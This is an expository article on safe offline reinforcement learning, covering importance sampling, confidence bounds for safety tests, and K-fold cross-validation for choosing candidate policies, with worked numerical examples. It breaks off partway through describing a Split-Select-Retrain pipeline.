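# K-fold cross-validation for choosing policies in safe offline reinforcement learning

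## Safe policy improvement with a single data split

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose a sequence of actions that collects as much reward as possible. In the offline form, it learns only from recorded data and tries nothing out while it learns. Safe offline reinforcement learning replaces the old policy with a new one only if a statistical test, at an error level the user chose beforehand, shows that the new policy performs acceptably. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) sets out the usual method, which splits the data once and uses one part to find a new policy and the other to test it, so neither step uses all the data. K-fold cross-validation is a standard way to get more use out of limited data. It divides the data into K parts and uses each part for testing in one round and for learning in the others. A designer can apply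 it within the first part of the split, to compare ways of learning a policy, or to the safety test itself. These two uses have very different effects on the statistical guarantee.

### Judging a new policy from old data

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each state. A trajectory is one recorded episode of states, actions and rewards. On a shopping website, it might cover all of one customer's visits, with the site's choice of advertisement as the action and a reward of 1 for each click. The return R(τ) of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The performance J(π) of a policy π is its expected return. The behaviour policy generated the recorded data, and the baseline policy is the one in use now, though they are often the same.

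The direct way to estimate J(π) is to run π and average the returns, but in some fields running an untested policy is too risky. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), a companion paper, lists automatic dosing of the anaesthetic propofol, patient diagnosis and marketing among the applications that this risk holds back. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates J(π) from trajectories the user already has from older policies.

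The old trajectories contain the wrong mix of actions, since a different policy chose them. Importance sampling corrects the mix by giving each return a weight. If the behaviour policy π_b took actions a₁, …, a_T in states s₁, …, s_T, the importance-weighted return under the new policy π is

R(τ) × [π(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / π_b(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that π takes action a in state s. The chance that one state follows another after a given action is the same under both policies and cancels out of the ratio, so the formula needs no model of the environment.

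Suppose that each customer visits a site twice and sees advertisement A or B on each visit. Every customer clicks on A, nobody clicks on B, and the return is the share of visits with a click. The behaviour policy shows A with probability 0.5, and the new policy shows it with probability 0.8. If a customer sees A twice, the return is 1 and the weight is (0.8/0.5) × (0.8/0.5) = 2.56, so the importance-weighted return is 2.56. If the customer sees A once, the return is 0.5 and the weight is (0.8/0.5) × (0.2/0.5) = 0.64, so the importance-weighted return is 0.32. If the customer sees B twice, the importance-weighted return is 0. These cases have probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 under the behaviour policy, so the expected importance-weighted return is 0.25 × 2.56 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.80. This equals the true performance of the new policy, which gets a click on 80% of visits. Without the weights, the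 expected return would be 0.5, which is the performance of the behaviour policy.

The importance-weighted return is an unbiased estimate of J(π) as long as π never takes an action that the behaviour policy would never take in the same state. If π does take such actions, the estimate is too low on average, because returns are never negative and the data are missing part of π's behaviour. This bias does not invalidate a lower bound on J(π).

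A single importance-weighted return can lie far outside the range of ordinary returns, as 2.56 does here. Because the ratios multiply, the largest possible weight in this example would be 1.6²⁰, about 12,000, with 20 visits instead of two, and a few rare trajectories would dominate the average.

### What the user may demand

The user sets two numbers in advance. The performance floor J_min is the lowest performance that the user will accept, often an estimate of the baseline policy's own. The error level δ is a small probability such as 0.05. An algorithm takes the dataset and outputs either a policy or No Solution Found, which leaves the baseline policy in place. It is safe if

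Pr(the algorithm returns a policy π with J(π) < J_min) ≤ δ.

J(π) here is the true performance, which nobody knows, and the probability runs over all the datasets that the behaviour policy might have generated.

The safety requirement says that, before the data are collected, the probability that the algorithm will return an unacceptable policy is at most δ. As Thomas (2015) explains in his dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this does not mean that a returned policy is acceptable with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, an algorithm that outputs No Solution Found on 95% of datasets and an unacceptable policy on the other 5% is safe at δ = 0.05, even though every policy it returns is unacceptable. An algorithm that always outputs No Solution Found is also safe, so we compare safe algorithms by how often they return a good policy.

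Other papers state the aim slightly differently. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires that, with high probability, the new policy performs no worse than the baseline by more than a slack ζ. "Safe" can also mean that a policy's expected cost J_c(π) stays within a budget, as in *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026). The same test applies to costs if an upper confidence bound on cost replaces the lower bound on return. *Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues) gives the example of an insulin pump whose updated software must cause no more episodes of low blood sugar than the previous version.

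### Two policies, one dataset

A lower confidence bound is a number L, computed from data, that lies below the true performance with probability at least 1 − δ. A policy passes the safety test if L is at least J_min. If the user fixed a single policy before looking at the data, this test already meets the requirement, because an unacceptable policy passes only if L exceeds its true performance, which happens with probability at most δ.

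Once the algorithm searches for a policy on the same data, the argument fails. Thomas and colleagues illustrate the trouble with just two policies. Suppose both are below the floor and the algorithm tests both on the full dataset, returning one that passes. Call E₁ and E₂ the events that the first and the second pass by mistake. The algorithm errs if either event happens, and

Pr(E₁ or E₂) ≤ Pr(E₁) + Pr(E₂) ≤ 2δ.

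The error can get that high when each test errs with probability δ and the two mistakes never coincide. This is plausible for policies that prefer opposite actions, since data that happen to favor one count against the other. If the mistakes were independent, the figure at δ = 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, which is hardly any better. With twenty policies the sum reaches 1 and the guarantee is empty, and a real search compares far more. This is the multiple-comparisons problem. Thomas tried the shortcut in preliminary experiments, picking the policy with the highest lower bound on all the data and then testing it on the same data. The error rates were much too high.

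The risk of error accumulates in the same way when an algorithm runs again with each new batch of data. If it tests at level δ every time, the probability that it has accepted at least one bad policy after k rounds can be as high as kδ. The 2015 paper gave this figure as 2δ, an error that Thomas (2017) corrected in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*.

One remedy is to make each test stricter. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, study one-step decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. They learn k candidates on one part of the data and test each on the other part at level δ/k (the Bonferroni correction), so the k error probabilities sum to at most δ. In simulations with five candidate settings and δ = 0.05, their method returned a policy worse than the baseline in at most 5% of runs, over more than 2,000 repetitions. With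 1,000 or more data points, it also found improvements more often than two versions of the 2015 method. With 500 or fewer, a simpler method that tested only one candidate did better.

Thomas and colleagues took the second approach, testing only one policy. A safe algorithm can choose that policy by any method, provided that it tests the policy on data that weren't used to choose it. A medical trial, by contrast, may have to test many hypotheses because the researchers want to know about every symptom.

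### The algorithm line by line

1. Divide the trajectories into training data and safety data. Thomas and colleagues put one fifth into the training data and four fifths into the safety data.
2. Search with the training data for a single candidate policy π_c.
3. Compute the lower confidence bound L for π_c from the safety data, at error level δ. If L ≥ J_min, return π_c.
4. Otherwise return No Solution Found.

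Any learning method could supply the candidate in step 2, but one that looks only at estimated performance tends to choose badly. A policy that strays far from the recorded actions has erratic importance weights and a poor lower bound, so it will fail in step 3 however good it is. Thomas and colleagues therefore use the training data to predict the lower bound that each policy in the search would get from safety data of the known size. A policy's score is its estimated performance if the predicted bound reaches J_min, and the predicted bound otherwise. The search first moves towards policies that look likely to pass and then, among those, towards the one with the highest estimated performance.

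The candidate search estimates performance with weighted importance sampling, which divides the sum of the importance-weighted returns by the sum of the weights. This estimate varies less than the plain average of the importance-weighted returns, but it is biased. The bias may lead the search to a worse candidate, but it cannot weaken the guarantee because step 3 does not use this estimate.

With few training trajectories, the search overfits and finds a policy that seems certain to pass the safety test but then fails it. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, an online tutorial from the University of Massachusetts on algorithms with such guarantees, uses a hack that doubles the width of the predicted margin during the search and leaves the safety test unchanged. The 2015 paper has a more principled remedy, a K-fold search that limits how far the candidate may move from the initial policy.

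### Why the guarantee holds

The proof conditions on the training data, D₁. The safety data is D₂, and L(π_c, D₂) is the bound in step 3.

The search for the candidate π_c uses only D₁ and possibly some random numbers, so π_c is fixed once these are given. The trajectories are independent of one another, so conditioning on D₁ does not change the distribution of D₂. We can therefore treat π_c as a policy fixed before D₂ was drawn, and L(π_c, D₂) exceeds J(π_c) with probability at most δ.

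If J(π_c) ≥ J_min, the algorithm cannot make a safety error, since it returns either an acceptable policy or none. If J(π_c) < J_min, it errs only when L(π_c, D₂) ≥ J_min. In that event L(π_c, D₂) > J(π_c), which has probability at most δ. So Pr(error | D₁) ≤ δ for every possible D₁, and the average over all D₁ gives

Pr(error) ≤ δ.

The averaging step gives a slightly tighter bound, Pr(error) ≤ δ × Pr(J(π_c) < J_min), because an error can occur only when the training data lead to an unacceptable candidate. If the search produces an unacceptable candidate 30% of the time, the error probability at δ = 0.05 is at most 0.015.

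Even if an algorithm is safe at δ = 0.05, more than 5% of the policies it returns can be unacceptable. Suppose that 90% of candidates are unacceptable and 5% of these pass, while half of the acceptable ones pass. Then 4.5% of all runs return an unacceptable policy and 5% return an acceptable one, so the algorithm is safe at δ = 0.05 but nearly half of the policies it returns are unacceptable. Haroon and Fleming give the same warning about their certificates for the composition of a training set, where the error rate among certified cases can exceed δ if certification is rare.

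The proof holds regardless of how the search for a candidate policy works, as the UMass tutorial also notes. The candidate may come from a neural network, a doctor's judgement or cross-validation within D₁, as long as D₂ is not used to choose it. The proof requires independent trajectories, a bound L that is valid at level δ, and a single use of D₂. It also assumes that the environment will behave after deployment as it did during data collection. Thomas and colleagues concede that the guarantee is only approximate when the environment drifts, as customer behaviour does.

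### Three ways to compute the lower bound

Thomas and colleagues ran their algorithm with three bounds. Let X₁, …, X_n be the importance-weighted returns of the candidate on n safety trajectories, with mean X̄ and standard deviation s.

Their first bound comes from a concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. It replaces every X_i above a threshold c by c itself. With Ȳ and s_Y for the mean and standard deviation of the clipped values, the bound is

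L = Ȳ − √(2 ln(2/δ) × s_Y² / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Clipping can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound on the clipped mean is also a lower bound on J(π_c). The benefit of clipping is that the last term of the bound contains c instead of the largest possible value of X_i. The threshold c must not depend on the values it clips, so the method uses one twentieth of the X_i to choose c and only the rest to compute L.

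Student's t-test gives the second bound, L = X̄ − t × s/√n, where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The formula is correct if X̄ is normally distributed. By the central limit theorem, this is nearly true for large n, but convergence to a normal distribution is slower when the returns have heavy upper tails, as importance-weighted returns often do.

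The third uses a version of the bootstrap called BCa. It draws n values from X₁, …, X_n with replacement, takes their mean, and repeats this 2,000 times. L lies near the low end of these means, after a correction for bias and skew.

Only the concentration inequality makes the guarantee exact, meaning that the error probability is at most δ at every sample size. With the t-test or the bootstrap, the error probability is approximately δ and may be larger, and Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that uses them "semi-safe". They compared the three methods on a gamma distribution, chosen for its heavy upper tail, with between 20 and 2,000 samples and 100,000 trials. At a permitted error rate of 5%, the concentration inequality produced no errors. The t-test's error rate was below 5% for small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed around 5% throughout.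 When Thomas repeated the comparison with a million trials, the bootstrap's error rate was a little above 5%.

Exact guarantees require more data. On mountain car, a standard test problem where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, the concentration inequality never allowed a change of policy with 50 trajectories, but did with 900. The t-test needed fewer trajectories and the bootstrap needed the fewest. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions reached an optimal policy.

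Thomas and colleagues defend the approximate bounds by arguing that medical researchers routinely rely on the bootstrap and that, with many trajectories, assuming normality may be less false than assuming the environment doesn't change. That is a fair argument about total risk, but the normality assumption is still not exactly true, so a user who needs a strict ceiling on the error rate can use only the first bound.

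### What the split costs

A simpler bound shows the price of splitting in round numbers. Suppose that the estimates X_i all lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the exact lower bound

L = X̄ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The square root is the margin by which the candidate's average on the safety data must exceed the floor. For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00. If 800 of 1,000 trajectories are used as safety data, the margin is √(3.00/1,600), or about 0.043. If only 200 are used, the margin doubles to √(3.00/400), or about 0.087.

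The number of safety trajectories can determine whether a better policy passes the safety test. Suppose the floor is 0.50, the candidate's true performance is 0.56, and single-trajectory estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3. With 800 safety trajectories, the average has to reach 0.543, which by a normal approximation it does about 94% of the time. With 200, it has to reach 0.587, and the same policy passes only about 11% of the time. When the candidate fails, the user keeps the baseline policy and misses the improvement.

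If the safety test could use all 1,000 trajectories, the margin would be 0.039, so holding out 200 of them adds less than 0.005. The main drawback of using 800 trajectories for the safety test is that the search has only 200 from which to find a good candidate. A larger training set would help the search but widen the margin, and choosing the split is itself a problem. For comparison, testing five candidates on 800 trajectories with the Bonferroni correction gives a margin of 0.054.

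Real importance weights have a much wider range than these estimates, and Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range. Thomas and colleagues give an example from a simplified mountain car problem with 20-step episodes. The importance-weighted returns could reach about 10^9.4, although the largest among 100,000 trajectories was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, even though the true value cannot be negative. The clipped concentration inequality gave 0.154 on the same data. The margins of 0.043 and 0.087 therefore illustrate the effect of sample size, but they are a poor guide to how many trajectories a real application needs.

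### K-fold cross-validation

A single split uses each trajectory either to learn a policy or to test one, while ordinary K-fold cross-validation uses each trajectory for both, in different rounds. Cross-validation estimates how well a learning procedure works, meaning an algorithm with fixed settings that turns any dataset into a policy. The user first divides the dataset at random into K disjoint folds of roughly equal size, keeping each trajectory whole within one fold. In round k, for k = 1, …, K, the procedure learns a policy from all folds except fold k, and the user scores that policy on fold k. The cross-validation estimate is the average of the K scores.

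With 1,000 trajectories and K = 5, each round uses 800 trajectories to learn a policy and 200 to score it. Over the five rounds, each trajectory helps to learn four policies and score one. The user gets one average score and five policies, which are generally all different. Any two of the policies share 600 training trajectories.

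## Cross-validation inside the training data

A user can run K-fold cross-validation on the training data without using the safety data. In their 2015 version, Thomas and colleagues use the folds to choose a single number, α, which limits how far the candidate policy can differ from the user's initial policy. The rest of the single-split algorithm stays the same, with one candidate and one safety test.

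### How a candidate overfits

The candidate search scores many policies on the same training trajectories and keeps the best, so the winning score is partly luck. Suppose the floor is 0.50 and the search compares 100 policies that all have a true performance of 0.45. Single-trajectory estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, so the average for one policy over 80 training trajectories has a standard error of 0.3/√80, or about 0.034. If the 100 errors are independent, the highest average will be about 2.5 standard errors too high, at 0.534. The t-test margin for a safety test on 320 trajectories is about 0.028. The predicted lower bound is therefore 0.506, above the floor, and the search picks a policy that seems certain to pass.

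On the safety data, this policy needs an average of at least 0.528. That is more than four standard errors above 0.45, so the policy will almost never pass. The failure is harmless in one sense, because the user keeps the baseline policy, but the algorithm has used its only test on a bad candidate. A candidate with a true performance of 0.56 would have passed about 97% of the time.

Importance weights make the problem worse because a flexible policy can copy the actions from the few training trajectories with the highest returns, whether those returns came from good decisions or good luck. The weights on those trajectories then grow while the others shrink. This raises the policy's estimated performance, but any gain that came from luck won't recur on new trajectories.

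### Mixed policies

The usual remedy for overfitting in machine learning is regularisation, which penalises a model for being complex. The strength of the penalty is a setting that cross-validation can choose. Thomas and colleagues carry the idea over to policies by treating a policy as more complex the further it is from an initial policy π₀. Instead of adding a penalty, they restrict the search to mixed policies of the form

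μ(a|s) = α π(a|s) + (1 − α) π₀(a|s),

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and the search may choose any policy π. If α = 0, the only possible candidate is π₀ itself. If α = 1, there is no restriction.

Suppose α = 0.5 and π₀ takes an action with probability 0.4. The mixed policy then takes that action with probability 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if π never takes it, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if π always does. The probability therefore stays between 0.2 and 0.7, whatever π the search finds. In general, mixing can move a probability at most a fraction α of the way from its value under π₀ to 0 or 1.

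If π₀ generated the data, the restriction also limits the importance weights. In this example, each ratio for the action lies between 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, whereas without mixing it could range from 0 to 2.5. The difference becomes large as the ratios multiply over a long trajectory.

The shopping website from the previous section shows the effect. In this example, each customer visits 20 times, π₀ shows advertisements A and B with probability 0.5 each, and π always shows A, the one every customer clicks on. The mixed policy shows A with probability 0.5 + α/2, which is also its true performance. The last column below gives the lower bound that a t-test on 320 safety trajectories would produce if the sample mean and standard deviation equalled their true values.

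| α | True performance | Largest possible weight | Standard deviation of one weighted return | Lower bound with 320 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.490 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 6.7 | 0.39 | 0.514 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 38 | 0.84 | 0.522 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 190 | 1.73 | 0.490 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3,325 | 8.4 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | −93 |

With a floor of 0.50, the largest α that passes is about 0.28. The policy that always shows A is perfect, but 320 trajectories from π₀ are too few to certify that it meets even the floor. A smaller step performs worse but is much easier to certify.

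Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, regard this preference for small steps as a drawback, because an algorithm that deploys one policy at a time keeps returning to the same region. They propose deploying several different safe policies at once and learning from the combined data. This helps users who can keep collecting data, but those with one fixed dataset have to accept the small step.

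In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) describe the same trade-off in an advertising system for banks. With probability 1 − ε, their policies show the offer that looks best, and otherwise they show another offer. The data come from a policy that chose offers at random. A larger ε made a policy's performance easier to estimate but also made it worse. They fixed ε at 0.1, whereas the 2015 method uses the data to choose α.

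Mixing has two limits that α cannot remove. The candidate keeps a share 1 − α of every probability in π₀, including those of bad actions. If π₀ takes a harmful action 10% of the time and α = 0.5, the candidate will take it at least 5% of the time. Mixing also controls the weights only if π₀ resembles the behaviour policy. Thomas recommends setting π₀ to the behaviour policy if there is only one, or to the policy that learning began with. Otherwise, he suggests a policy that gives every action equal probability, which may differ greatly from the policies that produced the data.

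### The score

Both the search and the cross-validation use the score from the previous section. Let m be the number of trajectories in the safety data. For a policy μ and a set of trajectories D, with estimated performance Ĵ(μ, D) and predicted lower bound L̂(μ, D, m), the score is

f(μ, D, m) = Ĵ(μ, D) if L̂(μ, D, m) ≥ J_min, and L̂(μ, D, m) otherwise.

The set D contains n trajectories, but the goal is to predict the bound that the safety test will compute from m trajectories. The prediction therefore uses the average and spread from D with m as the sample size, so the margin of the t-test becomes t × s/√m. The concentration inequality works in the same way. The bootstrap draws m values with replacement instead of n.

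Without this adjustment, no value of α could seem good enough in cross-validation with the concentration inequality. The last term of that bound is 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(m − 1)), where c is the clipping threshold. At δ = 0.05 and m = 320, it equals 0.027c. If m were instead the size of a four-trajectory fold, it would equal 2.87c. The average of values clipped at c can't exceed c, so the bound would be negative for every policy.

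L̂ is a prediction with no guarantee. If the spread in D is unusually small, L̂ will be too high, and the candidate may fail a test it seemed certain to pass.

### The search step by step

Thomas and colleagues set K to 20 or to half the number of training trajectories, whichever is smaller. If there are 400 trajectories in total, 80 (one fifth) are for training and 320 are for the safety test. Half of 80 is 40, which is more than 20, so K = 20 and each fold contains 4 trajectories.

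1. Divide the 80 training trajectories into 20 folds of 4.
2. Take a value of α. For each fold, search the other 76 trajectories for the π whose mixture with π₀ has the highest score. Then score that mixture on the 4 trajectories in the fold. Both scores use m = 320.
3. Average the 20 held-out scores to get one number for this α.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for other values of α, and keep the value α* with the highest average.
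5. Discard the policies from the folds. With α fixed at α*, search all 80 training trajectories for the best mixture. This is the candidate π_c.
6. Run one safety test on π_c with the 320 safety trajectories.

Only α* carries over from the folds to the candidate in step 5. The candidate generally differs from all 20 policies scored for α* in the folds.

Held-out scores reveal the overfitting in the earlier example. The lucky policy averaged 0.534 on the trajectories used to select it, but its expected average on a held-out fold is its true performance, 0.45. If α is large enough for the search to find such policies, the held-out scores will be poor. If α is very small, the held-out scores will be reliable but no better than those of π₀. The α with the best average held-out score is usually somewhere in between.

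The sizes for other datasets follow from the same rule.

| Total trajectories | Training | Folds | Trajectories per fold | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| 200 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 160 |
| 400 | 80 | 20 | 4 | 320 |
| 900 | 180 | 20 | 9 | 720 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 4,000 |

### Why the guarantee is unchanged

Let D₁ be the training data, D₂ the safety data and U all the random numbers that the algorithm uses to form folds and search for policies. Every fold is a subset of D₁. The held-out scores for each α therefore depend only on D₁, U and the number m, and so does the chosen value α*. The last search also uses only D₁, U, α* and m. We can write the result of the whole procedure as

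π_c = h(D₁, U, m)

for some function h, however complicated.

The one-fifth rule fixes m, the size of D₂, in advance, so m does not depend on what the safety trajectories contain. U is also independent of D₂. Given D₁ and U, the candidate policy is fixed, and D₂ is still a set of independent trajectories that were not used to choose it. The proof for a single split therefore applies without change, and the algorithm still returns an unacceptable policy with probability at most δ.

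The guarantee covers the candidate from step 5 but not the 20 policies from the folds, because the safety test evaluates only that candidate. The guarantee is exact with the concentration inequality and approximate with the t-test or the bootstrap, as it is without folds. The user doesn't need a Bonferroni correction for the number of folds or values of α, because all those comparisons take place before the safety test.

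The proof fails if the safety data help to choose α. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) compares its own method for safe learning with a modified version of the 2015 algorithm. This version learns one policy on the training data and mixes it with the baseline in eleven proportions, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. It computes a lower bound for every mixture on the held-back safety data and returns the mixture with the highest bound. Ten of the eleven mixtures differ from the baseline, so at δ = 0.05 their error probabilities can add up to 0.5. The actual chance of an error is probably much lower, because neighbouring mixtures tend to pass or fail together, but it is no longer guaranteed to be at most δ.

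That benchmark did not rely on the guarantee. Its designers tried ten values of δ on a gridworld and chose δ = 0.9, which gives a confidence of only 10%. They report that δ = 1 gave the best average performance but was strongly unsafe with small datasets. The benchmark is a fair test of the 2015 algorithm as a tuned competitor, but it doesn't measure how well the algorithm performs at δ = 0.05 with α chosen by k-fold cross-validation.

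### What the user gains

The folds change the probability that the candidate is good enough to pass the safety test, but they do not give the test more data. In the example with 400 trajectories, the test uses 320 with or without the folds, and the margin for a given candidate is the same. If the plain search returns the overfitted policy with performance 0.45, the user almost certainly gets No Solution Found. If the folds lead the search to a policy with performance 0.56, the user gets an improvement about 97% of the time.

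Better candidates can also reduce the error probability below δ, because the bound from the previous section is δ × Pr(J(π_c) < J_min). If cross-validation cut the probability of an unacceptable candidate from 30% to 10%, the bound at δ = 0.05 would fall from 0.015 to 0.005. The user cannot count on such a reduction, since nobody knows these probabilities in practice.

### The experiments

On mountain car with the concentration inequality, the plain search produced a safe improvement with 900 trajectories, and Thomas and colleagues state that the K-fold search needed only 400. They give no plot or error bars for the K-fold result. Their plot for the plain search covers only 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 trajectories, so it doesn't show whether that search would also have succeeded with 400 or 500, and the saving may be smaller than 500 trajectories.

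Most of their comparisons use an incremental version of the algorithm, called Daedalus2. It collects a batch of trajectories with the best policy so far, searches for a new candidate, tests it (partly on old safety data) and repeats. The 2015 paper applies it to three problems at δ = 0.05, with the estimated performance of the initial policy as the floor:

- a gridworld, where the program has to cross a 4 × 4 board within 10 steps, with batches of 100 trajectories;
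- mountain car, with batches of 50;
- digital marketing, where the program chooses advertisements for visitors to a large company's website, with batches of 50 to 500.

The K-fold search improved performance early on, when there were few training trajectories. The program used folds only until the first new policy passed the safety test, then switched to the plain search. Thomas and colleagues also tried keeping the folds for the whole run, but this took much longer and brought little further improvement. They report this result without a plot, too. Theocharous and colleagues repeat the finding in 2020 with the same K-fold search and rule for K, but report only the digital marketing study.

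Unacceptable policies rarely passed. The error rate was zero in the gridworld and digital marketing, and below 0.6% in mountain car, for every bound, with and without folds, compared with a permitted rate of 5%. These results agree with the proof but add little to it, especially in digital marketing, where the curves average only 10 trials, compared with 100 for each of the other two problems.

Thomas gives a fuller comparison in his dissertation, where he runs the search and the safety test once on a fixed dataset. In the gridworld with 50 trajectories, only the bootstrap with folds ever changed the policy. With 700 trajectories, all versions found improvements. Folds greatly improved the results with the concentration inequality but slightly worsened them with the bootstrap. In mountain car and digital marketing, folds also helped mainly when combined with the concentration inequality.

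His explanation is that overfitting had stopped being a problem by then, and cross-validation sometimes chose an α that was too small. This fits how the two bounds behave. The concentration inequality penalises large importance weights heavily, so limiting them helps even with hundreds of trajectories. The bootstrap is less strict and can certify larger steps, so an unnecessary limit reduces performance more. The dissertation therefore qualifies the 2015 conclusion, since with plenty of data cross-validation can reduce performance as well as waste computing time.

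All of this evidence comes from the researchers who proposed the method and their collaborators, and later comparisons do little to isolate the effect of the folds. Sawarni and colleagues test against two versions of the 2015 method that use the same search but different lower bounds. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) adopts the bootstrap safety test for driving policies, accepting a candidate if the lower bound exceeds the current policy's estimated performance on the same test data. That rule applies to the last step of the algorithm and doesn't cover how to choose α.

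### Very small folds

A fold of four trajectories gives a very noisy score. With a standard deviation of 0.3 per trajectory, the average over the fold has a standard error of 0.15. If the standard deviation is treated as known, the predicted bound for the earlier candidate with true performance 0.56 will fall below the floor on about 41% of folds, although the same policy would pass the real safety test about 97% of the time.

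Averaging over the folds removes much of this noise, because the 20 scores together use all 80 trajectories. Using fewer folds would make each score steadier but leave less data for the search. With K = 5, each fold would contain 16 trajectories, and the search would have 64 instead of 76. The chosen α would then suit a smaller training set than the one in step 5, and a smaller set usually requires more caution.

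Rare rewards make small folds even less informative. Theocharous and colleagues report that in the digital marketing simulator, only about 0.38% of steps earn a reward when the program chooses between the two types of advertisement at random. If clicks were independent and every trajectory had the maximum of 20 steps, a fold of four trajectories would contain no clicks about 74% of the time. Every policy's estimated performance on such a fold is zero, so the fold can't help to choose between values of α. With 3,000 trajectories, each fold contains 30, and the chance that it has no clicks drops to about 10%.

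The concentration inequality is also hard to apply to small folds, because one twentieth of the returns is reserved for choosing the clipping threshold c, and in a fold of four that is less than one trajectory. For sets of fewer than 200 returns, Thomas picks one return at random as the threshold and computes the bound from the rest. This leaves three returns in a fold of four and one in a fold of two. A single value has no sample standard deviation, so the formula gives no score for a fold of two. Under the rule for K, this happens in any dataset of up to 200 trajectories.

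Cross-validation also cannot account for events that are missing from the training data. In the website example with α = 0.5, about nine tenths of the variance comes from customers who see A on at least 17 of their 20 visits. Under π₀, only about one customer in 780 sees A that often. Roughly nine out of ten training sets with 80 trajectories contain no such customer, so the estimated spread is far too small in the search and in every fold. The safety data may well contain none either, which is one reason the t-test is only approximate for importance-weighted returns.

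### An average of two kinds of score

The score f is an estimate of performance on some folds and a predicted lower bound on others, so its average over folds is neither. The average also doesn't estimate the probability of passing the safety test.

Suppose the floor is 0.50. With α = 0.3, the predicted bound reaches the floor on all 20 folds, and the estimated performance is 0.54 on each. With α = 0.9, ten folds give an estimated performance of 0.85, and the other ten give a predicted bound of 0.25. The averages are 0.54 and 0.55, so the algorithm chooses α = 0.9, even though its predicted bound is below the floor on half of the folds.

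The switch between the two scores matters little if the margin is small. For the policy with performance 0.56 and a margin of 0.028, the average score would be about 0.55. The switch matters more if the importance weights vary widely, because the predicted bound has no lower limit, while the estimated performance stays between 0 and 1. Suppose a fold contains the weighted returns 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 40, and the random rule picks 40 as the threshold. The concentration inequality then gives a predicted bound of 0.5 − 0.027 × 40, or −0.58. If the rule picks 0.5 instead, it clips the 40 and the penalty nearly disappears, so one random draw can change the average for a given α.

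A designer could avoid some of these problems by pooling the 80 held-out importance-weighted returns for each α. The algorithm would then calculate one estimated performance and one predicted bound from all 80 values, instead of averaging 20 scores from four values each. This too is an approximation, because the pooled returns come from 20 slightly different policies. But pooling would not weaken the safety guarantee, because the proof allows any rule that uses only the training data.

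### Computing time

For each α, K-fold cross-validation searches for a policy K times. Thomas and colleagues maximise over all α between 0 and 1 and don't prescribe a list of values. If a user tries eleven values with 20 folds, the algorithm runs 220 searches to choose α and one more to find the candidate, instead of just one. The 2015 experiments used CMA-ES, an optimiser that repeatedly samples a group of policies and moves towards the better ones, so each search scores many policies. With the bootstrap, each score requires 2,000 resamples. If every search scored 1,000 policies, the 221 searches would need 442 million resamples, each with 320 values.

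Computation time limited the experiments. Thomas and colleagues would ideally have run the incremental version after every new trajectory, but they used larger batches to save time. In the digital marketing study for his dissertation, Thomas ran the K-fold versions with at most 30,000 trajectories and the plain versions with up to 100,000.

Using a single validation set takes less computation than cross-validation. For their bank advertisements, Theocharous and colleagues divide the data into three parts. They run fitted Q iteration, a method that repeatedly improves its estimates of the long-term value of each action, on the first part. After each iteration, they compute a lower bound for the resulting policy on the second part and keep the policy with the highest bound so far. They compute the final bound on the third part. This takes one learning run instead of hundreds, but the trajectories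 in the second part never help to train the policy, and the choice depends on a single division of the data. They had 20,000 randomly served visits from one bank and 250,000 from another to divide between validation and testing. With only 80 training trajectories, a separate validation set is harder to spare, and the many short searches also take less computation.

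## Comparing learning procedures across folds and retraining the winner

The 2015 search uses folds to choose one number, α, and keeps the same learning algorithm throughout. A user usually also has to choose which algorithm to run, how large a neural network to train and how cautiously to treat actions that are rare in the data. Each combination of choices is a learning procedure, and the user can compare procedures with folds too. The user runs every procedure on part of the data, scores the resulting policies on the rest and averages the scores for each procedure. The user then takes the procedure with the highest average and runs it again on all the data.

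Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues call this method Split-Select-Retrain in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022). They designed it for small datasets, such as the few hundred demonstrations a person might record for a robotic arm.

### The pipeline

A(D) denotes the policy that procedure A learns from dataset D, and V̂(π; D) denotes an off-policy estimate of policy π's performance, computed from D.

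1. Divide the trajectories at random into a training half and a validation half. Do this K times, starting from the full dataset each time, to get the pairs (R₁, S₁), …, (R_K, S_K), where R is for training and S for validation.
2. For each procedure A, compute the average score

   G(A) = (1/K) × [V̂(A(R₁); S₁) + … + V̂(A(R_K); S_K)].

3. Keep the procedure A* with the highest average.
4. Run A* on the whole dataset and deploy the resulting policy.

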